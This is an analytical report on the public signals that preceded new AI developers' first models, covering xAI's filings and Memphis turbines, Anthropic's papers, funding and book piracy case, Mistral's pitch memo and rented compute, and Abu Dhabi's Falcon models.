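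xAI filed a Form D on 5 December 2023. It had sold $134.7 million of a planned $1 billion in shares to four investors, the first of them on 29 November, according to OODA Loop. The form also disclosed a binding agreement for the purchase of the remaining $865 million. Until then, outsiders had known only what Musk chose to tell them about the company's ownership. In November he had said that investors in X would own 25% of xAI, as Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, reported, but that remark gave no idea of how much new cash the company wanted.

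The next day Musk wrote on X, "We are not raising money right now." ThePrint's *Elon Musk says his AI firm xAI is not raising funds* reported the denial and noted that Reuters could not establish whether he was right. Read narrowly, the two statements are compatible, because xAI had no need to look for more money if investors had already committed to buy the rest. But a reader who saw only the post would have thought xAI was doing without outside money, when it had just arranged for a billion dollars.

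Musk issued two more denials in January 2024. When Bloomberg reported that xAI had secured $500 million towards a $1 billion goal, he replied that this was "simply not accurate", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk denies report indicating his AI startup, xAI, has raised $500M* (2024). On 26 January the Financial Times reported that he was seeking up to $6 billion. *Let's talk about why Elon Musk needs $6 billion for xAI* (Garfinkle, 2024) recounts that he had denied this by the afternoon. Exactly four months later xAI announced a $6 billion round, with Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Fidelity among the investors (Fortune, 2024). Musk may have been telling the truth each time, since plans change and talks can begin later. For outsiders judging the company's means, though, the anonymous sources were a better guide than Musk, and the form was better than either because xAI was legally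 required to file it.

The amounts also allowed a rough estimate of what xAI could build. At $28,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 36,000 H100s, not counting servers and buildings. That is slightly more than a developer needs to pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in ninety days. The May 2024 round was six times as large. Grok was already a month old when xAI filed the form, so nobody could have used either figure to anticipate it.

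### Memphis

On 5 June 2024, seven months after Grok's release, the Chamber of Commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, announced at a press conference that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Local officials had already been negotiating privately with the company for months, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center, an environmental law group, has since taken xAI to court, so its timeline is one side's account, though most of the entries concern dated documents, photographs and public meetings.

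Musk said in early September that xAI had brought its Colossus cluster online with 100,000 H100s in 122 days. Counting back from 1 September puts the start of work at about 2 May, roughly five weeks before the announcement. Hardiman notes in *Environmental groups say xAI violating federal law with turbines* that the cluster stands in a former Electrolux factory. Satellite images would have been little help in those weeks because xAI didn't need to clear a large plot or put up a new roof. An observer would have had to notice new equipment around an old building.

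xAI found electricity harder to arrange than a building. It asked the local utility for 150 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, and the other server parts, the network and the cooling roughly double that. Anyone who saw the request could have estimated the cluster's size. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that generates most of the region's power, has to approve requests above 100 megawatts. Its board approved xAI's request in November 2024, two months after xAI had started running the cluster with the help of gas turbines it had brought to the site.

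The turbines are the reason so much is known about the site. The center's timeline shows who found out what:

| Date | Who learned it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Local officials | xAI's plans, through private negotiations |
| 5 June 2024 | The public | xAI would build a supercomputer in Memphis |
| Summer 2024 | Local residents | xAI was installing rows of gas turbines |
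| 1 August 2024 | Southern Environmental Law Center | The Shelby County Health Department had no permits on file for the site |
| 26 August 2024 | The Health Department | Three local and national groups wanted it to investigate the turbines |
| January 2025 | The Health Department | xAI wanted a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock |
| 9 April 2025 | Southern Environmental Law Center | Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines |
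| 24 April 2025 | Southern Environmental Law Center | Thermal images showed more than 30 of them running |

An analyst searching for air permits in Memphis would have found nothing until January 2025, a month before Grok 3 was released. The county required no permit for the turbines because it considered them temporary. The Environmental Protection Agency contradicted that policy a year later, stating that even portable turbines need a permit. Residents saw the turbines arrive about half a year before they appeared in the permit records. The center's lawyers could recognize that permits were missing only because residents had already told them about the turbines.

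After the aerial photographs appeared, Mayor Paul Young claimed that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The center and SouthWings, an organisation that provides flights for environmental groups, flew over the site again with a thermal camera, which can distinguish working turbines from idle ones by their heat. They found that at least twice as many were hot. In its coverage of the photographs, Data Center Dynamics wrote that xAI had a permit for 15 turbines, but the company had only applied for the permit. The county granted it on 2 July 2025, after a threat of legal action had led xAI to remove the turbines that the permit did not cover.

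These images are the most striking evidence in the case, but they came two months after Grok 3, so nobody could have used them to anticipate it. The useful signals for that model were the June 2024 announcement, the power request and the residents' reports. They gave observers more than half a year to conclude that xAI was about to train something much larger than Grok-1. Grok-2 complicates this slightly because it was arguably the company's first competitive model. xAI released it in August 2024, and it ranked high on a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots' answers. Colossus was not finished by then, so xAI must have trained most of Grok-2 elsewhere.

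xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, followed a similar course. The Chamber announced it in March 2025 without explaining how xAI would power it. In May the center published documents showing that the company was considering between 40 and 90 turbines, in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025). In July an affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The public had no sign that turbines were running there until neighbours complained about the noise in November, and xAI applied for a permit for 41 of them only in January 2026. Journalists had the site filmed with a thermal drone for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over 27 turbines that it said lacked a permit, according to Earthjustice's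 *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

### The effect of Musk's fame

Musk's fame weakens the early part of the case most. Several newsrooms were following him in the spring of 2023, and people close to his plans were willing to talk to them. If an unknown engineer had filed the same company paperwork in Nevada, probably no one would have read it. Musk's name also affected coverage of the chip order. When High-Flyer bought a similar number of GPUs, the Chinese press described them as a fund's trading equipment, whereas reporters immediately linked Musk's purchase to a language model. The comparison is not quite fair, because High-Flyer had probably not yet decided to build a language model, but it suggests how much a buyer's name can affect what reporters infer from the number of chips.

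Musk's fame also helped xAI move faster. An ordinary founder could hardly have recruited eleven experienced researchers within months, drawn on a social network's posts and raised $6 billion in the company's second year. xAI's speed is therefore a poor guide to how quickly other newcomers will move, even if they leave the same kinds of records.

The later evidence depends less on Musk's fame. Any American company that sells shares under the same rules must file a Form D, although fewer people would read one from a founder without Musk's following. Large gas turbines are noisy whoever owns them, and neighbours in Southaven complained about a plant that an obscure affiliate, MZX Tech, had bought. They could have worked out from the noise that somebody was generating a lot of electricity, but to learn that it was for training AI models, they would have needed to trace MZX Tech to its parent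 company.

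## Anthropic between its founding and the release of Claude

Anthropic was much more forthcoming than Musk, whose plans for xAI reached the public in pieces, often despite his denials. Between its founding in January 2021 and the release of its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, Anthropic announced two large funding rounds and published detailed papers, signed by its staff, about language models that could hold a conversation. It said little about when it would release a product. It also didn't say where it got its books, and their source became public only in a copyright case in 2025.

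### The departures from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. He had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI said only that the project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

Readers of an online forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, soon used Twitter posts, LinkedIn profiles and one another's reports to list who else had left. The list included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, along with Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and Amodei's sister Daniela. The thread also contained false leads, such as an engineer who had left to run his own project. A later commenter estimated that 90% of the people discussed had joined Anthropic.

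Nobody in the thread knew what the new project was. Some readers were more concerned about OpenAI and wondered who was left there to work on safety. They had noticed the departures but did not treat them as a sign that a new frontier developer was forming. The names alone would have justified that guess, because the group included several of the people who had built the best-known language model of the time. This kind of evidence was public about two years before Anthropic's first model, compared with only four months for xAI.

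Anthropic introduced itself on 28 May 2021, when it announced $124 million from investors led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems, and listed GPT-3 among its team's earlier work. The trade press was again interested in where the staff came from. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine former OpenAI employees besides the Amodeis, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the number at around twelve.

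Amodei did mention a product of sorts in the announcement. He said Anthropic would build more capable and reliable systems, "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", although he expected to concentrate on research at first. This was easy to overlook because it had no date and came after OpenAI's description of the project. The founders continued to emphasise research. In a March 2022 interview quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused kind of research bet".

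### A chatbot in the research papers

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) described Anthropic's attempt to make a general-purpose assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers had trained seven language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and connected them to a chat window. Contract workers asked for help with any task that involved text, saw two answers and picked the better one. An ordinary language model only continues text, so the researchers placed 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite assistant before each exchange, and the model continued in the same manner.

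An appendix says the training data contained 400 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest model needed about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the researchers' figure. That is about a seventh of what DeepSeek used two years later for its first general-purpose model. About 370 Nvidia A100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could have done the work in a month. High-Flyer owned thousands of these chips by then, so this model alone would not have made Anthropic stand out to anyone counting them.

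In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues published the next major paper on the assistant, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which explained how they had used workers' choices to train it. They first trained a separate "preference model" to predict which of two answers a person would choose. They then had the assistant generate answers and adjusted it towards those that the preference model scored highly. For about five weeks, they gave the workers a newly trained assistant roughly every week and used the data collected with each version to train the next. They gathered about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. They published the helpfulness data for anyone to use.

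In the paper's tests, workers preferred the assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers warned that many of the writers' questions were easy. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, the assistant said yes. When challenged, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number. Training on human feedback raised the larger models' scores on nearly all the standard tests the researchers tried, and they concluded that models trained this way would be "more user-friendly and deployable".

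By April 2022, eleven months before Claude came out, a careful reader of Anthropic's papers could have known that the company had a working chatbot. The papers gave the size of the underlying model, the training method and the chatbot's typical mistakes. They also included sample conversations, from which readers could judge the chatbot's quality. To avoid showing only the best answers, the researchers generated 17 for each question, ranked them with the preference model and printed the middle one. Safe Superintelligence, a later start-up, has published no papers, so outsiders have had no comparable evidence of its work.

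It was much harder to infer whether Anthropic would ever offer the chatbot to the public. The chat window and weekly updates resembled product development, but they were also a sensible way to study the researchers' stated problem, since nobody can test whether an assistant is harmless without building one. Bai and colleagues also named two similar projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA, so a reader looking for the next popular chatbot would have had at least three candidates.

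### The second funding round

Anthropic raised $580 million later in April 2022. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the round on April 29 and named Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as lead investor. Anthropic then had about 40 employees.

This was far more money than the published research seemed to need. High-Flyer had paid about $155 million for Fire-Flyer II, so $580 million would have bought three to four clusters of that size. One cluster of 10,000 A100s, running at the same 40% of peak speed, could have repeated the training of the 52-billion-parameter model in a little over a day. A company with 40 employees could hardly have spent most of the money on salaries and other costs. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that much larger models were coming.

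Anthropic more or less confirmed this in its announcement. It planned to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" and study how models change as they grow, and Amodei said the company was gradually assembling what it needed to make "usable, integrated AI systems". Together with the two papers, the announcement was probably the clearest public sign before ChatGPT that Anthropic might turn its assistant into a product, though it gave no date and was otherwise about safety research.

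### The Claude that stayed inside

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It disclosed this in *Core views on AI safety*, a long statement of its strategy published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

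In the same statement, Anthropic said that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress across the industry. Its papers therefore showed only the minimum of its abilities, and outsiders could not tell how much more it could do. The papers also could not have shown when Claude would be released, because Anthropic said the timing depended partly on its competitors' releases.

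The only evidence that Anthropic was ahead in 2022 is its own statement, made when it had a product to promote. In another forum thread, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at the very front. The commenter could reconcile that remark with Anthropic's statement only by supposing that Claude had been better than any public model but no better than other companies' private models.

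Four months before Claude's release, independent evidence was already public that Anthropic had one of the strongest models outsiders had tested. In November 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reported standardised tests of 30 models from 12 organisations, including a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had not released but had let the testers use. Anthropic's model came third for accuracy, behind an OpenAI model and a Microsoft and Nvidia model with ten times as many parameters. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) attributed this result to training with human feedback, which allowed smaller models to compete with much larger ones.

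OpenAI was already selling access to the top-scoring model, so Anthropic's model was not ahead of the public state of the art on these tests. But the result doesn't settle how good the withheld Claude was, because the tested model may not have been Claude and the tests didn't measure how well a model deals with people in conversation, which had been Anthropic's focus. The testers also could not get access to some strong competitors, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which the two companies had described in papers. Outside testing can reveal what papers leave out, but testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission.

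After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a rival chatbot from Anthropic would have surprised few people in the industry. In December Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022), which described how to train an assistant to be harmless using an AI model's judgments, guided by written principles, instead of human judgments. A few outside companies tried Claude in closed tests, and early in 2023 the press reported that Google had invested in Anthropic. These were stronger signs of a coming product than anything in the 2021 papers, but they appeared at most a few months before Claude's release.

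### Seven million books

Anthropic's data collection began earlier than any of this and stayed hidden for longer. In August 2024 three authors sued the company for copying their books. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought internal messages and records into court, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) set out what they showed:

| Date | Collection | Copies downloaded | What the public knew about Anthropic at the time |
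|---|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3 | 196,640 | Amodei and others had left OpenAI for an unnamed project |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis | at least 5 million | The company had launched with $124 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | at least 2 million | It had a chat assistant and had raised a further $580 million |

All three were pirate libraries, collections of books copied without the copyright holders' permission. Ben Mann, a co-founder whose departure from OpenAI the forum readers had recorded, downloaded the first two himself. Anthropic had begun collecting books at least three months before it announced its existence. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training models on the books was lawful but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

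According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Anthropic downloaded the two larger collections through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Before the last download, its engineers compared the seven million books available with the five million they already had, and took only the two million they lacked. BitTorrent users can usually see the internet addresses of the computers they exchange pieces with, so the downloads may have left some trace. But an address does not necessarily identify a company, and nobody would have had much reason to look for an AI start-up among people sharing pirated books.

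The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, called the seven million copies a "stunning revelation" in *Mixed decision in Anthropic AI case*, so authors' representatives evidently had not known the scale of the piracy. Anthropic had been linked to pirated books before the ruling, since the plaintiffs discussed Books3 in their complaint of December 2024, but that was nearly four years after the first download.

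The appendix to the December 2021 paper had offered one public clue. It lists 128 billion tokens of "internet books" among the training data but gives no origin for them, as it does for most of the smaller sources. The researchers had removed duplicates and used each text only once. If a typical book runs to about 130,000 tokens, they would have needed about a million different books, five times as many as Books3 contains. A reader who worked this out might have wondered where a company less than a year old had found them. Library Genesis is a plausible source, since Mann, whom the paper credits with leading the company's data collection, had downloaded it six months earlier. Anthropic resisted telling the court which copies it had used for training.

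The books were important to how Anthropic built its models. When the company later stopped training on pirated copies, its models suffered a "performance hit", according to its own records, and it looked for replacements of the same quality. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He contacted major publishers about licences, and his team then approached distributors and retailers and bought millions of printed books to scan. This involved far more outsiders than the downloads had, and any business his team approached could have noticed that an AI company was buying books in bulk.

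## Mistral's founders, funding memo and first models

In June 2023 the French company Mistral AI had no model, papers or product, but it had told investors in a memo what it would build, when, and on how many chips. The press published the memo eight days after Mistral announced its first funding round and 98 days before it released its first model. Outsiders can therefore compare the plan with the results, which is rarely possible with a young private company. Readers of Anthropic's papers, by contrast, could see a working chatbot but had to guess what the company would do with it.

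### The founders and the seed round

Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, where they had worked on the language model LLaMA. Meta introduced LLaMA in February 2023, and its weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, soon leaked. The third founder, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind, where he had worked on Chinchilla, a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text.

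Mistral was founded on 28 April 2023, although École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives the date as February. In mid-June it raised €105 million in a seed round, a start-up's first formal sale of shares. Taylor (2023) reports in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* that this was the largest seed round recorded in Europe and that Mistral's first employees had started work only days before. A job advertisement listed a team of 12 people.

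The French state could learn about Mistral without a formal early-warning system. The founding team also included Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs. Bpifrance, the state-supported investment bank, invested in the funding round, and the digital minister publicly congratulated the company.

Foreign observers had plenty of press coverage, but it was vague about timing. Silicon Republic found only a single-page website and could not tell whether Mistral had a prototype or a schedule. Taylor relayed a Financial Times report that Mistral would release a model in early 2024.

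### What Mistral promised investors

The start-up news site Sifted published the full memo on 21 June. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, described mixed reactions to the funding round. Some people welcomed it as a milestone for European technology, while others saw it as a sign that investors had lost their judgement. Mistral's intentions were therefore public and had attracted attention, but observers disagreed about whether it could carry them out.

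Mistral AI's seven-page *mistral.ai strategic memo* set out unusually specific plans. By the end of 2023, Mistral planned to have trained a family of text models that beat ChatGPT 3.5 and the March 2023 version of Google's Bard "by a large margin", as well as every open-source model. It planned to publish some of these models for anyone to use and reserve the strongest for paying customers. In the first half of 2024, it planned to produce an assistant small enough to run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. It expected to raise another 200 million (it did not state the currency) in the third quarter of 2024 to train models better than GPT-4. It aimed to offer the best technology in the field within four years.

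Mistral planned to build up its computing power over the summer of 2023, then rent 1,536 H100s for a year from September. It would train on text scraped from the web and on high-quality licensed material. Some of its early investors were content providers, and Mistral expected them to help it obtain more material. It had already identified its first five employees, all experienced researchers at large technology companies. A separate product team would grow to six people by the end of the first year, so that the researchers could concentrate on the models.

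An analyst had good reason to discount some of the funding memo's claims, because Mistral wrote it to raise money. The boldest claim was that the team's know-how would make training 10 to 100 times more efficient than public methods. Nobody outside the company could check that in June 2023, and it is still hard to check because Mistral did not disclose how many tokens it used to train its first models.

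### The promises and the results

The best independent measure of Mistral's early models is Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard on which xAI's Grok-2 later ranked high. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how it turns the votes into ratings. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, the gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. In the standard Elo formula, borrowed from chess,

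P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Ratings change as new models join and the organisers revise their method, so the table compares only ratings from the same date.

| Promise in the memo | What Mistral did | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat ChatGPT 3.5 "by a large margin" by the end of 2023 | Released Mixtral in December 2023 | Mixtral 1121; GPT-3.5 Turbo 1105 (March version) and 1117 (June version) |
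| Beat all open-source models by the end of 2023 | Released Mixtral in December 2023 | Mixtral 1121; next best open models 1110 |
| Build an assistant for a 16-gigabyte laptop in the first half of 2024 | Released Mistral 7B in September 2023 | Mistral 7B 1031; Meta's Llama 2 13B 1012 |
| Reserve the strongest models for paying customers | Released Mistral Large in February 2024 without publishing its weights | Mistral Large 1157; June 2023 version of GPT-4 1158; leading model 1253 |
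| Rent 1,536 H100s from September 2023 | Thanked three computing suppliers by name | None; Mistral did not disclose how many chips it used |
| Train on licensed as well as scraped text | Did not identify its sources | None |
| Raise 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 | Raised €385 million in December 2023 | Not applicable |

Mistral was early with almost everything it announced. It released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023, after three months' work. The model has 7.3 billion parameters, which take up 14.6 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Without compression, it only just fits on the kind of laptop Mistral had promised it would run on. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in Mistral's own tests, the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on every benchmark.

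The same day, Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) disclosed that the company was already training much larger models and moving to new architectures. The funding memo had named one possible architecture, mixture of experts, which DeepSeek also adopted. A reader of both documents could have guessed at Mixtral ten weeks before it appeared.

Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. It was on time, but it did not beat ChatGPT 3.5 by a large margin. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reproduces ratings from 22 December, which imply that voters would prefer Mixtral to the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo only about 52% of the time. The figure is also about 52% against the best rival open models, although Jiang and colleagues call that lead large.

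Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got less favourable results when they gave Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo identical prompts (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*). Mixtral scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (68.8% against 67.8%), but much lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (60.8% against 71.0%) and on writing code (45.1% against 74.4%). Mixtral came out ahead on a different coding test in Mistral's own paper, so the choice of benchmark matters a good deal. Overall, these results put Mixtral roughly level with a model that OpenAI had offered since the spring, which was still a considerable achievement for a company less than eight months old.

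Mistral Large has the best claim to be the company's first competitive model. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024), the announcement of 26 February, ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models generally available to programmers. Independent ratings from a month later, in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, broadly support this, although Mistral Large trailed the newest GPT-4 by more than 90 points. The models above it were versions of GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, which could look things up online, and Anthropic's three Claude 3 models, which came out the week after Mistral Large. In the memo, Mistral expected to raise the money for a model better than GPT-4 no earlier than the third quarter of 2024, so it was ahead of its own plan when it matched an older GPT-4 in February.

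Mistral also raised money early. Four months after the seed round, Clark and Palazzolo reported in *Mistral, a Wannabe OpenAI of Europe, Seeks $300 Million* that the company was looking for more. Orrick's *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023) reports that it raised €385 million in December, nearly twice the planned sum. Mistral had expected public institutions and states to join this round, but the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led it.

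Mistral departed most from its memo in how it handled training data. It had criticised OpenAI for keeping its training data secret, but then kept its own secret too. Jiang and colleagues report that Mixtral was trained on a larger share of non-English text than Mistral 7B, but they do not identify the sources of either model's data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral obtained the licences it had planned.

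### Renting the computer

At 40% of their peak speed, the planned cluster's 1,536 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in thirty days, enough to train a model with Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. In a full year they could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of California's threshold. That year would cost between $20 million and $40 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. Mistral probably paid more because H100s were scarce in 2023, but its seed round could cover the cost.

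Buying the chips would have cost about $43 million, so renting them for a full year was not much cheaper. The advantage of renting was speed, since Mistral did not have to wait for deliveries or find a building with enough power.

Renting also removed nearly all the physical evidence that gave away xAI's site in Memphis, since any purchase records and permits were in the cloud company's name. A satellite photograph of the data centre could not have identified the tenant. Mistral's share would also have been hard to pick out, because 1,536 H100s with their cooling and other equipment draw only about 2 megawatts, compared with the 150 megawatts that xAI requested. The only people certain to know what Mistral was renting were its own staff, the supplier's staff and anyone they showed the contract to. A government that wanted to know would have had to ask the supplier.

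Most public information about Mistral's computing suppliers comes from the acknowledgements in its papers. In the Mistral 7B paper, Jiang and colleagues thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for round-the-clock help with their cluster. They also thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's public supercomputing programme. In the Mixtral paper, they thanked CoreWeave and Scaleway, a French cloud provider. This fits the plan in Mistral's memo to start with large providers and add European ones as they grew.

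The papers do not show how much of the work each supplier's machines did, and they came out after the models. Mistral's use of Leonardo might have been visible earlier, because operators of public supercomputers usually allocate time through applications, and an award can leave a record that a private rental does not. Mistral named Microsoft's Azure cloud as a distributor of Mistral Large but did not disclose where it had trained the model.

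Mistral has since begun to acquire its own sites. It borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to build a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, about nine times as many as it had planned to rent in 2023, according to *Mistral raised €105M at seed with 6 employees, 4 weeks in* (Dominguez, 2026). It is now Europe's most valuable AI company, at €21 billion, and has until spring 2027 to keep its promise to have the best technology within four years.

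### Authorship as a predictor

Investors judged Mistral mainly by what its founders had already built. Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led the seed round, listed the founders' earlier projects in its post *Building With Mistral* (2023) and described the founders as among the few people in the world who had trained large language models at scale. Another investor gave Smith and Lewin much the same reason for investing.

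LLaMA was arguably the best predictor available in June 2023. Its author list was public before Mistral existed. Its weights were also in circulation, so outsiders could test the quality of the work themselves, which they could not do with a closed model from OpenAI or DeepMind. The seed round adds little further evidence, because investors put up the money on the strength of the founders' record.

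However, many teams with similar credentials did not succeed as frontier developers. Inflection AI, one of whose founders had co-founded DeepMind, raised far more money and still fell behind. Another Chinchilla author, Laurent Sifre, co-founded H Company in Paris, which raised a $220 million seed round in May 2024 and later specialised in software that operates other programs. A list of everyone who had worked on a leading model would have included Mistral's founders, but most of the people on it would not have gone on to found a successful frontier developer.

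An outsider could not know which of the LLaMA paper's fourteen authors could repeat the work without Meta's computers and engineers. The number of colleagues who followed the founders to Mistral would therefore have been useful to track. Contrary Research reports that Mistral had hired over half of the LLaMA team by January 2024. The author lists suggest a smaller number. Only four of the fourteen, including the two founders, signed the Mistral 7B paper, and the same four signed the Mixtral paper. The higher figure may include people who worked on LLaMA without being authors.

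After September 2023, outsiders could download Mistral 7B and build on it, so they no longer had to judge Mistral by its founders' record. By 7 December, two days before Mixtral appeared, LMSYS had rated several chatbots that other developers had built from Mistral 7B. The highest-rated, Starling, scored 1083, only 29 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

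## Abu Dhabi's state-funded Falcon models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, had no investors to persuade, so it never needed a pitch memo like Mistral's. It announced its first language-model project in a press release in December 2021. Seventeen months later it released Falcon 40B, which topped the best-known ranking of open models. The press release was public, but it described an Arabic model, and the foreign trade press treated the project as one.

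### A laboratory with no AI centre

Abu Dhabi's government created the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) in May 2020, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global centre*. The council sets the emirate's research strategy and pools its research money, as AD SME's *Advanced Technology Research Council* explains. That November, it opened the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) to carry out applied research.

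TII's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global center for advanced technology research* (2020) listed seven centres, none of them for AI: quantum research, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. TII said it had "committed long-term funding" but gave no amount. It also reported that scientists from around the world had joined within two months of its first board meeting.

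Foreign recruits and state money showed that Abu Dhabi was buying research capacity, but not what it would use that capacity for. Digital Watch's *Abu Dhabi unveils pioneering global centre for advanced technology research*, a notice on a digital policy site, repeated the seven fields. TII also agreed to fund research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in a three-year deal, but AI was only one of the five areas Caltech named. In 2020, an analyst looking for future language-model developers would have had little reason to pick TII.

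### Noor and LightOn

TII (2021) gave the first clear signal on 23 December 2021, when it announced an agreement with LightOn, a small company in Paris, to build a platform for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). The first product was to be the largest Arabic language model yet.

LightOn started in 2016 as a maker of optical processors and turned to language models in 2020. It had trained a French model with 1.5 billion parameters and contributed to the architecture and training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion. This experience was relevant, but more than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM and few of them went on to build a leading model.

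TII launched its Arabic model, Noor, on 13 April 2022. *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) reported that the model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, and compared its design to GPT-3's. By then Ebtesam Almazrouei led an AI unit at TII. The following month, she and LightOn's Julien Launay published a paper with colleagues on the project's energy use, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022). A reader could therefore have known, a year before Falcon 40B, that a state laboratory was working with people who had helped design a much larger model.

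How much LightOn contributed became clearer only when it prepared to sell shares to the public. LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), which the French markets regulator approved that October, describes work for an unnamed research institute in Europe, the Middle East or Africa that wanted one of the best foundation models. The resulting model had more than 100 billion parameters. The client was almost certainly TII, since the description fits Falcon 180B, which LightOn's staff worked on.

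LightOn's largest client accounted for 85% of its revenue in 2022 and 95% in 2023, or about €9 million over the two years. That amount excludes computing, which clients of this service buy themselves. LightOn also placed some of its employees with a foreign client through an outside employment company. These employees may have appeared to work for the Paris start-up throughout, so someone tracking job changes could easily have missed them.

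### Falcon's training

Most of the technical record comes from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), published in November, after both main models were out. The team began writing its software in August 2022 and started training in December.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | April 2022 | 10 billion | not given at launch | unknown | 128 A100s |
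| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 384 A100s |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | up to 4,096 A100s |

Falcon 180B used slightly more training compute than DeepSeek's V3 did fifteen months later, but less than 4% of California's threshold. The hardware was not extraordinary for a government. Falcon's 4,096 A100s had the raw speed of about 1,300 H100s, fewer than the 1,536 H100s that Mistral planned to rent with its seed money. High-Flyer owned more than twice as many A100s.

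At 40% of their peak speed, the 4,096 chips would have taken about twelve weeks to complete the training run. Almazrouei and colleagues report that training ended in the first half of 2023, so the run was very probably well under way when TII released Falcon 40B on 25 May. Falcon 40B, which outsiders admired at the time, used less than a tenth of that run's training compute.

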